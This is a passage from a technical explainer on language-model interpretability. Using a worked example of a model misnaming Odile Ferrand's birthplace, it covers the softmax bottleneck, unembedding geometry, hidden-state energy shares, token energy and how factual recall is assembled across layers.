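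The improvement doesn't prove that the rank limit caused the original errors, since averaging several softmaxes changes the model in other ways. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested the limit more directly on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. Izzo took about 84,000 pieces of text, counted which tokens followed each one in the training data, and fitted these distributions with logits of rank 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The fit was much closer to the distributions than the predictions of even the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters, so something other than rank was limiting the models on these texts.

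Izzo's fit was easier than a real model's task, because Izzo could choose the best hidden state for each text, while a real model has to compute one from the words. The fit also covered only 84,000 contexts, while Pythia made about 300 billion predictions in training, so the rank limit could still matter for the whole language. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes the bottleneck as partly limiting models in practice and cites several earlier papers for this, but the abstract of one of them, Basri and Jacobs's *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (2026), questions whether the limit significantly affects large models.

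A wrong probability somewhere in the vocabulary is also a much smaller problem than "Lyon" being unable to rank first. Demeter and colleagues showed how the second problem could arise and called it *stolen probability*. Suppose the row for "Lyon" were exactly halfway between the rows for "Paris" and "Lille". Its logit would then always be the average of theirs, so one of them would always score at least as high. The same holds for any row inside the convex hull of the others, meaning that it is a weighted average of them. No hidden state can rank such a token above all the others.

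They looked for this effect in small recurrent networks, the kind of language model that came before transformers, with 50 to 200 dimensions. For each word that seemed to lie inside the hull, they recorded the highest probability it got on the training text, and they averaged the 500 highest values. In a standard network with 50 dimensions, the average was 0.004%, compared with 8.1% for a random set of words. With 200 dimensions, it was 0.113%, compared with 43.3%.

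In the networks that averaged several softmaxes, the figure for words inside the hull rose from 0.4% at 50 dimensions to 40% at 200. If we ignore the small constants these networks add to each word's score, a word inside the hull can never reach 50% under a single softmax, and averaging softmaxes doesn't raise that limit. An average of 40% over 500 words is therefore suspiciously high, and suggests that the approximate test included words that weren't inside the hull. Even so, the effect clearly weakened as the number of dimensions grew.

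Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test for whether any state can put a given token first. They started with a state equal to the token's own row. If another token scored higher, they reflected the state across the boundary where the two tokens tie, and repeated this until the original token scored highest or they reached a step limit. For the few remaining tokens, they used linear programming to either find a state that put the token first or prove that none existed.

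None of the seven language models tested, including GPT-2 and BERT, had an unreachable token. Among 143 translation models, 13 did, all from one collection whose models had 512-dimensional states. Most of the affected tokens were single characters or garbled fragments, and only two were recognisable word stems. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) used the same code on two transformer language models and found no unreachable word in either.

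A much quicker test for "Lyon" is whether any prompt, such as a request to repeat the word, makes the model rank it first. If one does, the row for "Lyon" is reachable. In the worked example, a state pointing along that row would give "Lyon" a logit of 96 and "Paris" only 28.8. If all rows had the same length and different directions, every token could rank first, because a state pointing along a token's own row would give that token the highest logit.

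Godey and Artzi (2026) proved in *Lost in Backpropagation* that the rank limit alone never prevents a model from ranking the correct token first, since two dimensions are enough. When the token rows lie at different points on a circle and the hidden state points along the correct token's row, lengthening the state raises that token's probability from $1/V$ towards 1, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. Any probability in between can be reached by choosing the right length.

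Real models normalise their states to a fixed length, but an extra dimension in which every row of the matrix is zero could take up the remaining length without changing any token's score. The proof shows that a suitable matrix exists, not that training finds one, so it doesn't replace the test by Grivas and colleagues. Basri and Jacobs show that even a random matrix can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of the most likely tokens, not just the top one.

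### What the matrix does to training

Godey and Artzi argue that the narrow output layer does its damage during training instead. After each prediction, training computes how every logit should change to reduce the error. If the next token was "Lyon" and the model gave it 15%, the entry for "Lyon" is −0.85, and the entry for every other token is the probability the model gave it. To correct the earlier layers, training has to turn this long list into a direction in the hidden state. It does so by taking a weighted sum of the rows:

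$$\nabla_h = \sum_v (p_v - y_v)\, w_v$$

where $p_v$ is the predicted probability and $y_v$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Different lists can give the same sum, and the earlier layers then receive the same correction. The information that distinguished the lists is gone.

Godey and Artzi found that 95–99% of the length of these lists was lost across GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3. They also report that the remaining part had a cosine of about 0.1 to 0.3 with the original. These findings are equivalent because the lost and remaining parts are perpendicular. If the lost part has 95% of the original length, the remaining part has 31%, and if the lost part has 99%, the remaining part has 14%.

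A loss of about this size is also expected from the dimensions alone. A random 4,096-dimensional subspace of a 128,000-dimensional space would keep about 18% of a vector's length. Godey and Artzi's more informative finding is that better-chosen directions could keep much more. For Pythia-1B, fewer than 1,000 directions could express 70% of the correction.

To see whether this slows learning, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about two billion parameters that had the same transformer layers but output matrices limited to ranks between 32 and 4,096. The rank-4,096 model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model reached after 11 billion. But a low rank also restricts which probabilities the model can express, so this comparison mixes the two effects. Rank 32 is far below anything in use. Between ranks 2,048 and 4,096, the average benchmark score rose by only 0.3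 to 0.6 points, depending on how the benchmarks are weighted.

In a second experiment, Godey and Artzi tried to separate the effects with an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. A transformer can express this rule for any vocabulary size, but with 131,072 symbols, a 106-million-parameter model failed to learn it properly at any learning rate they tried. They note that each symbol should still have appeared about 300 times. But each sequence was 64 tokens long, so the model saw only about five sequences per symbol, compared with more than 600 for the smallest vocabulary. That may have been too few examples to learn from.

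Godey and Artzi also tried three ways of reducing the loss of information, and all of them made training slower. If they are right about how the loss affects training, it might be one reason a model learns to give "Lyon" too little support. But they did not test factual questions, and losing part of a correction during training doesn't change how a finished matrix scores a given state.

### A readout that lags behind early in training

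The unembedding matrix also has to learn, and it may do so more slowly than the layers before it. He and colleagues studied this in models with public checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. If a token's logit changes between two checkpoints, the state may have changed, the row may have changed, or both. With $h$ and $w_v$ from the earlier checkpoint and $h'$ and $w'_v$ from the later one, the change in the logit is

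$$z'_v - z_v = (h' - h)\cdot w_v + h'\cdot(w'_v - w_v)$$

The first term is the effect of changing the state while keeping the old row, and the second is the effect of then changing the row.

To isolate the effect of the rows, He and colleagues used *readout swaps*, in which they multiplied the hidden state from one checkpoint by the unembedding matrix from another.

He and colleagues tested Pythia-1B on prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". After 1,000 training steps, the model's output matrix scored "is" higher. When they replaced it with the output matrix from the end of training and kept the hidden state the same, "are" scored higher. Over a set of such sentences, the swap raised accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

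The first result suggests that the state contained the answer and an immature readout missed it, but a second test makes the "is"/"are" case less convincing. The directions in which a model represents information can rotate during training, so He and colleagues also rotated the final matrix to match the early one as closely as possible. Accuracy then dropped to 56.6%, which means the benefit depended on the final matrix's particular orientation.

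The evidence from ordinary text is stronger. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, using the matrix from step 1,000 reduced the loss of Pythia-1B's states by 1.50 nats at step 256 and by 0.15 nats at step 512. A nat is the unit of loss measured with natural logarithms, so a reduction of 1.50 nats makes the correct token about 4.5 times as probable, in geometric mean over tokens. In every language, a matrix from another checkpoint still did better than the states' own matrix after rotation.

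By training step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, a probe could classify the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly from the model's state, while the model's own choice between the two verbs was at chance. That choice stayed at chance when the final layer's matrix was replaced with the one from any intermediate checkpoint. The state contained the subject's number, but not along the difference between the two verbs' rows in any of those matrices. The changes that training made to the rows would therefore not have been enough without changes to the states.

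He and colleagues also tracked how the matrix developed during training. They described every token's row at 32 checkpoints as a combination of shared directions, and measured when these directions changed most. In all three Pythia models they studied, this happened between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% of the way through pretraining. Around the same time, the rows began to reflect word meaning. By step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, probes could identify all 35 word categories tested, such as animal nouns, from the rows alone. OLMo-2-7B, which has a different design and training data, changed most at 1–3% of its first training stage, but that peak was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

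To test whether the unembedding matrix's learning rate affects the timing, He and colleagues trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in that rate. At a quarter of the normal rate, the normal rate and four times the normal rate, the typical direction in the matrix reached its peak strength at steps 128, 64 and 32, respectively. The gap between what a probe could decode and what the model predicted also closed sooner at higher rates. After 270 million tokens, the model with the highest rate had a loss 1.20 nats below the one with the normal rate. By the end of training, at 10 billion tokens, all the losses were within 0.06 nats of each other.

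These results don't show that the readout causes a finished model to answer "Paris". The lag was largest in the first 1% or so of training. Once the matrix had reorganised, each hidden state worked best with the matrix from its own checkpoint or a neighbouring one, and on several tasks the model's choices became as accurate as the probe's. The learning-rate experiment trained each model only once, and the unembedding matrix held about 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. None of the tasks tested recall of stored facts.

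Comparing two prompts is more informative for a finished model. Ruscio and Thompson looked for questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another. The model uses the same unembedding matrix rows for "Lyon" and "Paris" in both formats, so any change in the margin between the two names must come from the hidden state.

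## How much of the hidden state the answer takes up

In the Odile Ferrand example, the final hidden state is 64 units long. It extends 12 units along the row for "Lyon" and 12.5 units along the row for "Paris", which ranks first. The small extent along the "Lyon" row therefore doesn't explain why "Lyon" ranks lower, because the extent along the "Paris" row is almost as small.

### The answer's share of energy

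The *energy* of a vector is its squared length. Shares are easier to measure with energy than with length, because the energies of perpendicular parts add up to the energy of the whole. For example, a vector with perpendicular parts 3 and 4 units long has an energy of 9 + 16 = 25, but its length is 5 rather than 7.

With $h$ for the final hidden state and $u_a$ for the direction of the answer token's row, the *answer's share of energy* is

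$$\frac{(h\cdot u_a)^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2}$$

This is also the squared cosine of the angle between the state and the row. For "Lyon" it is 144/4,096, or 3.5%. Some other directions in the same state give a sense of scale:

| Direction | How far the state extends along it | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Row for "Lyon" | 12 | 3.52% |
| Row for "Paris" | 12.5 | 3.81% |
| A random direction | about 1 | about 0.02% |
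| "Lyon" row minus "Paris" row | −0.42 | 0.004% |

A random direction holds 1/4,096 of the energy on average, because the shares of 4,096 perpendicular directions add up to 100%. The direction for each name holds about 150 times as much. The last direction in the table determines which of the two names ranks higher, and it holds less energy than a random direction typically does.

The share also omits the sign of the support and the length of the token's row, which both affect the logit. Squaring removes the sign, so a support of −12 would give "Lyon" the same share but a logit of −18. In Llama-2-70B, Wendler and colleagues found that the rows had an average length of 1.52 with a standard deviation of 0.23. A token whose row is one standard deviation longer than average reaches the same logit with about a quarter less energy.

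We also can't add up the shares of different tokens, because their rows overlap. If the cosine between the rows for "Lyon" and "Paris" is 0.3, the two directions together hold 5.6% of the energy, although their separate shares sum to 7.3%.

### Why a small share can be enough

Suppose the rows for all the other tokens in Llama-2's 32,000-token vocabulary pointed in random directions. The state would typically extend about 1 unit along each row, in either direction. If the rows had length 1.5, most of the logits would lie between −3 and 3, and the highest would be around 6. "Lyon", with a logit of 18, would get a probability above 99%. Even a support of 7.7, or 1.4% of the energy, would give it a probability of about 50%.

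A share of 3.5% is therefore easily enough for a token to outrank unrelated ones. "Lyon" ranks second because a related token has slightly more support. In a model with 8,192 dimensions, a token would need about the same support to reach 50%, but the required share would be only 0.7% because the state has twice the energy, so shares from models of different widths aren't directly comparable.

To overtake "Paris", "Lyon" needs about 0.71 more units of support, which raises its share from 3.52% to 3.93%, a gain of 0.41 percentage points. If we instead move the state along the difference between the two rows, it is enough for "Lyon" to gain 0.15 points and "Paris" to lose the same amount. A share of 3.5% is hard to interpret by itself. It would suggest weak support if correct answers to similar questions typically had 8% in the same model, but not if they had 3% to 4%.

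*How much of the residual stream is "output token" focused?*, an undated personal blog post, reports an informal experiment that also found small shares in real models. By the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the part of the state in the space spanned by the rows of the 30 highest-ranked tokens had about 24% of the full state's length, compared with 11% for a random 30-dimensional space. In terms of energy, or squared length, the shares are roughly 5–6% and 1%.

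The post's estimate that 70–80% of the state is used for other things is too low if we measure energy, because even the 30 top candidates together held only a small part of it. The experiment covered only a few prompts, however. The 30 tokens were also chosen for their high scores, which accounts for some of the extra energy their space held compared with the random space.

### Subtracting the average state

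Some of the share for "Lyon" is unrelated to Ferrand. The baseline and contextual parts of its logit were both 9.0, so the average state over many prompts and the question each contributed 6 units of support.

Even if a question had no effect on the score of "Lyon", the average state's contribution alone would give the token a share of 36/4,096, or 0.9%. That is 36 times the share expected for a random direction, so anyone who compared the raw share only with that baseline could mistake it for evidence that the model had recalled something.

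To see what the question contributed, we can subtract the average state and calculate shares of what remains. Suppose the average state is 48 units long and has an energy of 2,304. The deviations from it then have an average energy of 4,096 − 2,304 = 1,792. If Ferrand's question produces a deviation of that size, the shares are:

| | Lyon | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the full state | 3.5% | 3.8% |
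| Share of the deviation | 2.0% | 1.5% |

The order has reversed, which matches the contextual margin of +1.25 in favour of "Lyon".

A raw share can also hide support for a token. If the average state extends −6 units along the row for a rare name and the question adds 6, the name's share is zero even though the question moved the state toward it. Subtracting the average reveals that shift. The model still scores the full state, so the subtraction helps explain a wrong answer but doesn't change which token ranks first.

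### Token energy

*Token energy* has a similar name but measures something else. It compares a state with all the rows of the unembedding matrix at once. Wendler and colleagues define its square as

$$E(h)^2=\frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_t \cos^2(h,w_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_s\sum_t \cos^2(w_s,w_t)}$$

where $v$ is the number of tokens and $w_t$ is the row for token $t$. The numerator is the mean squared cosine between the state and the rows. The denominator is the mean squared cosine among the rows themselves. A token energy of 100% means that the state is as closely aligned with the rows as they typically are with one another.

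If the rows were spread evenly in all directions, every state, even a random one, would have a token energy of 100%, so token energy is not a percentage of the state's energy. Low scores are possible because the real rows are concentrated in some directions. In Llama-2-70B, a quarter of the principal components (perpendicular directions ordered by how much the rows vary along them) account for half of the rows' variance.

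In 2024, Wendler and colleagues used token energy to follow Llama-2-70B through a translation task. Each prompt gave four example translations into Chinese and then a new word, such as the French "fleur". The correct answer was always a single Chinese token. They applied the logit lens at every layer to see how uncertain the prediction was and which language it favoured:

| Layers | Uncertainty of the prediction | Token energy | Favoured language |
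|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits, close to the maximum of 15 | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to about 30% | Chinese |

The percentages are root-mean-square values, so the squared quantity in the formula rose from about 4% to 9%. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words because most of the training text was English. The last layers then turn the concept into a word in the target language and discard information that the next token doesn't need.

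Around layer 40, the prediction went from almost uniform to fairly certain while token energy stayed about the same. A state can therefore favour a few tokens strongly without being closely aligned with the rows as a whole. Token energy rose when Chinese overtook English, but it doesn't show which language or word a state favours, so a state that favours "Paris" can have the same token energy as one that favours "Lyon".

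Token energy is also a poor test of whether an answer is missing. Raising the share for "Lyon" by 0.41 points would rank it first but directly change only one of the 32,000 terms in the numerator. Related tokens would change a little too, but the average would hardly move.

### Energy that barely affects the logits

Before the last layer, much of a hidden state's energy can be useful to later layers and positions rather than for predicting the next token. Wendler and colleagues suggest that this part of the state carries information about the input's context and the target language. The final hidden state is used only to compute the logits at its own position, so anything else it contains is left over from earlier layers.

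Some of these leftovers can be large without changing the ranking, because the unembedding matrix makes some directions affect the logits much more than others. Singular value decomposition sorts perpendicular directions by how much a step along each one changes the logits overall. Llama-2-70B's unembedding matrix has full rank, so every direction has some effect, but the weakest directions can have very little.

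Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, gave the name dark signals to the parts of hidden states that lie along the weakest directions, and found them essential for *attention sinks*. These are tokens, usually the first in the text, that receive attention when a head has little useful information to move. Parts of the hidden state that barely affect the logits directly can therefore still matter to later layers. Cancedda then tested filters on Llama-2-13B that kept the strongest and the very weakest directions but removed bands in between. Wendler and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a significant fraction of the directions can be removed as long as the attention sinks are preserved.

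Weak directions, which hardly affect the logits directly, can also change the output through the final normalisation. Stolfo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found *entropy neurons* in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2-7B that write mostly along these directions. Their output makes the hidden state longer, so the normalisation shrinks everything in it, including the support for every token.

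Suppose such neurons add 48 units perpendicular to all the token rows before the final normalisation. The state's length grows from 64 to 80, and normalising it back to 64 multiplies every logit by 0.8:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for "Lyon" | 18 | 14.4 |
| Logit for "Paris" | 18.75 | 15 |
| Margin | −0.75 | −0.6 |
| Share of energy for "Lyon" | 3.5% | 2.25% |

The model becomes less certain and "Lyon" loses more than a third of its share, but the ranking stays the same. In the earlier example, by contrast, a gain of 0.41 points was enough to put "Lyon" first.

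In real models, the directions are only approximately perpendicular to the rows, so the ranking can still change slightly. To check the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues measured what fraction of each neuron's output lay along the weakest directions. The neurons with the largest fractions also had the strongest effects through normalisation.

### Whether models keep the prediction apart

If most of a hidden state's energy serves other purposes, that energy could interfere with the prediction. Guda argues in the August 2026 preprint *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* that models prevent this by keeping most variation away from the predicted token's row. The preprint covers 18 open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS models. Their hidden states have between 2,880 and 8,192 dimensions.

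Guda first separates the part of each state that lies along the row of the token the model predicts next. For the Ferrand question, this would be the row for "Paris", because the analysis uses the predicted token whether or not it is correct. Guda then finds the directions along which the rest of the state varies most between prompts. The preprint treats a small group of leading directions and the next group separately. The remaining directions make up about 99% or more of the dimensions.

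To estimate how many dimensions the states really use, Guda calculates the *participation ratio*:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. Ten directions with equal variance give a value of 10, while one dominant direction gives a value close to 1.

For 224 short questions with one-token answers, the leading group had an average participation ratio of 4.0 in the ten instruction-tuned models. For 96 story openings, the average was 13.6. The ratio did not increase with model width in either case. Guda concludes that models make predictions through a narrow "interface" that stays about the same size as the models grow.

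The prompts may explain much of this narrowness. The 224 prompts were 16 versions each of 14 questions, and the averages of 14 groups can differ along at most 13 dimensions. In a later forum post about the study, Guda reports that changing the wording or format hardly affected the number of dimensions, while adding distinct items increased it substantially. The participation ratio of the remainder, between 33 and 65 on the short questions, did not grow with model width either, so the lack of growth is not specific to directions that matter for the prediction.

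Guda explains the narrow interface with a signal-to-noise argument. The signal is the winning token's lead, and the noise is any variation in the state that reduces that lead. Normalisation keeps the state's length almost constant, so a model can't protect the signal by making the state longer, but it can put most other variation in directions that barely affect the top tokens. Guda calls the argument a heuristic and concedes in the forum post that the measured dimensions don't establish it.

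A fixed total length constrains the hidden state less than the argument implies, because support for one token can still grow while everything else shrinks. In the worked example, "Lyon" has a support of 12 out of a possible 64, and turning the state about 0.6 degrees towards the token's row is enough to rank it first.

The argument predicts that the winning token's row is nearly perpendicular to the main directions of variation. Guda measured average angles of 84–87 degrees across layers, but this is not evidence that training pushed the row away from those directions, because random directions would give similar angles. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are 89.3 degrees apart on average, and a random direction makes an angle of about 84 degrees with the space spanned by 50 others.

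In the final layer, where the model computes its logits, the angles fell to between 73 and 82 degrees, depending on the prompts. If models were isolating the prediction from other variation, we would expect the separation to matter most in this layer. This late increase in alignment fits better with the rise in token energy that Wendler and colleagues saw in Llama-2-70B.

A change to the hidden state that is perpendicular to the top token's row can also remove that token's lead, because the lead depends on the competitor's score too. In the worked example, a step of 0.53 units perpendicular to the row for "Paris" can put "Lyon" first.

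Guda demonstrated the same problem in ten models. At a layer about 70% of the way through each model, Guda repeatedly rotated the part of the hidden state in the 12 leading directions. This did not change the component along the predicted token's row at that layer, but it changed the first generated token for 64% of prompts. Rotating the part in the next 16 directions changed that token for 28% of prompts.

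As a control, Guda rotated a random set of 12 directions, and the text first differed after about 23 tokens on average, versus about one for the leading directions. But a random set contains much less of the variation between prompts, so rotating it probably changes the state less. Guda also notes that nobody has repeated the analysis with the top-ranked token's row replaced by the second-ranked token's row or by a random direction. Using the second-ranked token's row would be especially informative.

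The study is more convincing as evidence that the rest of the state matters. At an early layer, halving the component along the row of the token that eventually ranked first changed the next-token probabilities by only 0.001 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Halving the remainder changed them by 0.047 nats. Shuffling the remainder's coordinates and randomly flipping their signs, which preserves its length, changed them by 2.85 nats.

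Guda infers that the remainder's direction matters much more than its size. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because shuffling typically moves the remainder by about 1.4 times its length, while halving moves it by only half its length. Later normalisation also undoes part of the halving.

In another test, Guda replaced the remainder at each step of text generation with the one from the previous step. In all ten models, every output diverged from the original no later than the second generated token. Since the remainder makes up nearly the whole state, this is close to using the previous step's entire state. The test doesn't show how much of the damage came from losing information about the current token and how much from losing information about the next one.

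## How information about the subject can outweigh the answer

The final hidden state may contain information about Odile Ferrand besides her birthplace. Some of it could favour "Paris", for example if she spent her working life there. Whether it changes the answer depends on how the model assembles the final state and how the extra information overlaps with the rows for the two cities.

### From the subject's name to the last position

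In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two older open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete statements such as "Beats Music is owned by". For each model, they used about 1,200 statements that it completed correctly, and they found that the process has three steps.

The model starts with *subject enrichment*, in which MLPs in the early layers add related information to the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to this state and measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In GPT-2, switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at this position lowered the share by about 88%, while switching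 off attention lowered it by less than 30%.

Meanwhile, the *relation signal*, information about what the statement asks for, moves from the other words to the last position. Attention at the last position then draws the requested fact from the subject's enriched state, a step called *attribute extraction*. Geva and colleagues located these steps by blocking attention from the last position over a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

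Geva and colleagues multiplied the output of each of GPT-2's attention layers by the unembedding matrix. For 68% of the statements GPT-2 completed, at least one layer's output ranked the eventual answer first. In the subject's own state at that layer, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, out of roughly 50,000 tokens. Attention therefore picks out one attribute from a state that ranks many other tokens higher. Some of these completions may not be recall, since Saynova and colleagues later doubted that GPT-2 had memorised many of the same statements.

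Even a single fact can take several layers to look up. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested Pythia-2.8B, a 32-layer model, on whether each of 1,500 athletes played baseball, basketball or American football. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information separately, and the team identified one that reads the sport from the athlete's name. The team multiplied this head's weights by the unembedding rows for the three sports to get a classifier that needed no training. It identified the sport from the hidden state at the name's last token 98% of the time.

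The same reader was about 90% accurate by layer 6. The five MLPs in layers 2 to 6 did most of the lookup, and the team thinks later MLPs mainly strengthened the result. The sport was still fairly easy to read when the prompt contained only the athlete's name, so the model looked it up without being asked. If larger models do the same for Ferrand, her state will contain her profession and other facts even when the question is only about her birthplace.

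The athletes were all people for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. The 98% therefore shows that a reader with fixed weights can work well across many people, but it provides little evidence about cases where recall fails.

### Crediting each component with its part of the logit

*Direct logit attribution* measures how much each part of the model adds to a token's score. Because the final hidden state is a running sum, the logit splits into one part for each term:

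$$z_v=\frac{1}{\sigma}\left[h_0\cdot \tilde w_v+\sum_{k=1}^{L}(a_k\cdot \tilde w_v+m_k\cdot \tilde w_v)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the number the final normalisation divides the state by, and $\tilde w_v$ is the row for token $v$ with the learned rescaling included. The attention output $a_k$ splits further into one term per head. Each head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so we can also separate the subject name's contribution to that output from the contribution of the rest of the question.

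For the Ferrand question, the logits of 18 and 18.75 might divide like this:

| Source | Lyon | Paris | Lyon minus Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Attention to the words asking for a city | 5.0 | 6.5 | −1.5 |
| Attention to Ferrand's name | 5.0 | 3.5 | +1.5 |
| MLPs at the last position | 7.0 | 7.25 | −0.25 |
| Total | 18.0 | 18.75 | −0.75 |

The model retrieved information from Ferrand's name that favours "Lyon", but the request for a city gave "Paris" an equally large advantage. The last column is more informative than the others because a component that adds 5 to every token's logit doesn't change the tokens' ranking.

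The method measures only direct effects. The early MLPs that look up Ferrand's birthplace act at the tokens of her name, and their output reaches the last position only through attention, so their effect appears under the attention heads in the table. The method also holds $\sigma$ fixed, although removing a component would change the state's length.

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) used direct logit attribution on 106 prompts covering ten relations, mostly in Pythia-2.8B. They found that several kinds of component each raised the correct answer's logit. *Subject heads* mostly attended to the subject's name, *relation heads* mostly attended to the words that specify the question, and *mixed heads* attended to both. MLPs at the last position raised the logits of many possible answers, such as many countries, without favouring the correct one. Often no single component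 could have produced the right answer reliably, and the model reached it by adding their contributions together.

Subject heads don't adapt their output much to the question. When the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan was from, a subject head still raised the score of "basketball". Relation heads raise the scores of much the same countries whatever the subject is. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top relation heads with outputs from other prompts, performance didn't fall on average. However, preliminary results suggested that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

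The effects are visible in how the model ranked answers when asked for the country of the Eiffel Tower. It put "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. "Belgium" fits only the question, which asks for a country, and "Paris" fits only the subject. A city that fits both could be a stronger competitor. If Ferrand worked in Paris, heads that retrieve cities associated with her might raise the score of "Paris", and so might heads that promote cities in general.

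Extending this to Ferrand is a guess, because Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts where the correct answer was among the top ten tokens, and the answer usually ranked first. They also call the boundaries between their types of head somewhat arbitrary. They classed a head as a subject head if it drew at least ten times as much of the answer's logit from the subject as from the relation.

### Token, subject and answer

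When we look for the answer in a hidden state, it is easy to confuse information about the answer with information about the current input token or the subject. In the prompt "Odile Ferrand was born in the city of", the current input token at the last position is "of", the subject is Odile Ferrand, and the answer is Lyon. The token "of" is the same for every person, so its contribution is part of the average state over birthplace prompts. Information about the subject differs from person to person, while information about Lyon should be similar for everyone born there.

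This suggests a way to measure the answer and the subject separately. We take one relation, such as birthplace, use the same wording for many people, and group their final hidden states by the correct city. With $\mu$ for the average over all $N$ people, $\mu_c$ for the average over the $n_c$ people born in city $c$, and $c(i)$ for the city of person $i$, the total variance splits exactly:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\lVert h_i-\mu\rVert^2=\sum_c\frac{n_c}{N}\lVert\mu_c-\mu\rVert^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\lVert h_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

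The first term on the right is the *between-answer* variance. The second is the *within-answer* variance, which is identity information because it distinguishes people who have the same answer. If the wording also varied, differences in wording would add to this term unless we averaged them out first.

Between-answer variance can overstate how much information the states contain about birthplace, because names often correlate with where people were born. Small groups also inflate it. With 200 people from 100 cities, two from each, assigning the cities at random would still put about half of the variance between answers. The measured share is therefore informative only when compared with the share after shuffling the answers.

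### Why a small share can be easy or hard to read

Suppose the states vary along only two perpendicular axes. Along the first, the averages for "Lyon" and "Paris" differ by 1, and each group varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2. Along the second, the two groups have the same average, but the states for different people vary with a standard deviation of 5.

If the groups are equally large, each group's average is 0.5 from the overall average, so the between-answer variance is 0.5², or 0.25. The total variance is 0.25 + 0.04 + 25 = 25.29. The answer accounts for about 1% of the variance, and identity information accounts for almost all of the rest.

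How well a reader can tell the two groups apart depends on its direction:

| Reader's weights on the two axes | Angle from the first axis | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0° | 99% |
| 0.995 and 0.1 | 6° | 82% |
| 0.9 and 0.436 | 26° | 58% |

A reader along the first axis makes an error only when the random variation exceeds 0.5, which is 2.5 standard deviations. A reader with weights of 0.9 and 0.436 still keeps the group averages 0.9 apart, but it also picks up 0.436 times the identity variation, which raises the standard deviation within each group to about 2.2. This reader is barely better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time, even though most of its weight is on the correct axis.

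A trained probe can choose its direction to avoid the identity variation. For two groups with the same normally distributed variation, the best direction is Fisher's *linear discriminant*:

$$S_W^{-1}(\mu_{\text{Lyon}}-\mu_{\text{Paris}})$$

Here $S_W$ is the within-group covariance. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions where people vary a lot for other reasons, and in the example it gives the second axis no weight. In thousands of dimensions, a probe could also use identity information to memorise its training subjects, so a high score on those people is weak evidence that it works on others.

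The unembedding matrix can't adjust to birthplace questions in this way, because its rows for the two names are the same in every context. Identity information that is perpendicular to the difference between those rows, $w_a-w_b$, can't change which name scores higher.

Large identity variation therefore isn't enough to cause many errors. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. If the reader overlapped that little with the second axis, the identity variation's standard deviation of 5 would shrink to less than 0.1 in its output, and the reader would still be right about 99% of the time. Identity information causes many errors only when it overlaps with the difference between the rows much more than chance would predict.

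Such an overlap is plausible when the identity information concerns other cities in Ferrand's life, because that information may point partly along the row for "Paris". But training penalises wrong predictions, so it should push the model to keep unrelated facts out of directions that decide between likely answers, though how far it succeeds has to be measured.

### Splitting the margin for one person

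We can measure the overlap for Ferrand by splitting the selection margin in the same way as the variance. With $d=w_a-w_b$ and normalised final states, the margin is exactly

$$M_i=\mu\cdot d+(\mu_{\text{Lyon}}-\mu)\cdot d+(h_i-\mu_{\text{Lyon}})\cdot d$$

The question's contextual margin of +1.25 might then turn out to have two parts of opposite sign:

| Part of the margin | Lyon minus Paris |
|---|---|
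| Average over birthplace questions | −2.0 |
| People born in Lyon, relative to that average | +3.0 |
| Ferrand, relative to other people born in Lyon | −1.75 |
| Total | −0.75 |

The model's margin averages +1.0 for people born in Lyon, so it would usually answer correctly. Ferrand's deviation from that average is large enough to cause an error. But the deviation could also mean that the model recalled her birthplace less strongly than usual.

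Comparing each logit with the group's average helps distinguish these explanations. If Ferrand's logit for "Lyon" is 1.75 below average and her logit for "Paris" is typical, weak recall is the more likely explanation. If her logit for "Lyon" is typical and her logit for "Paris" is 1.75 above average, something else about Ferrand is probably supporting "Paris", and direct logit attribution can show which heads contributed the increase. The average should exclude Ferrand and include enough other people born in Lyon to be stable.

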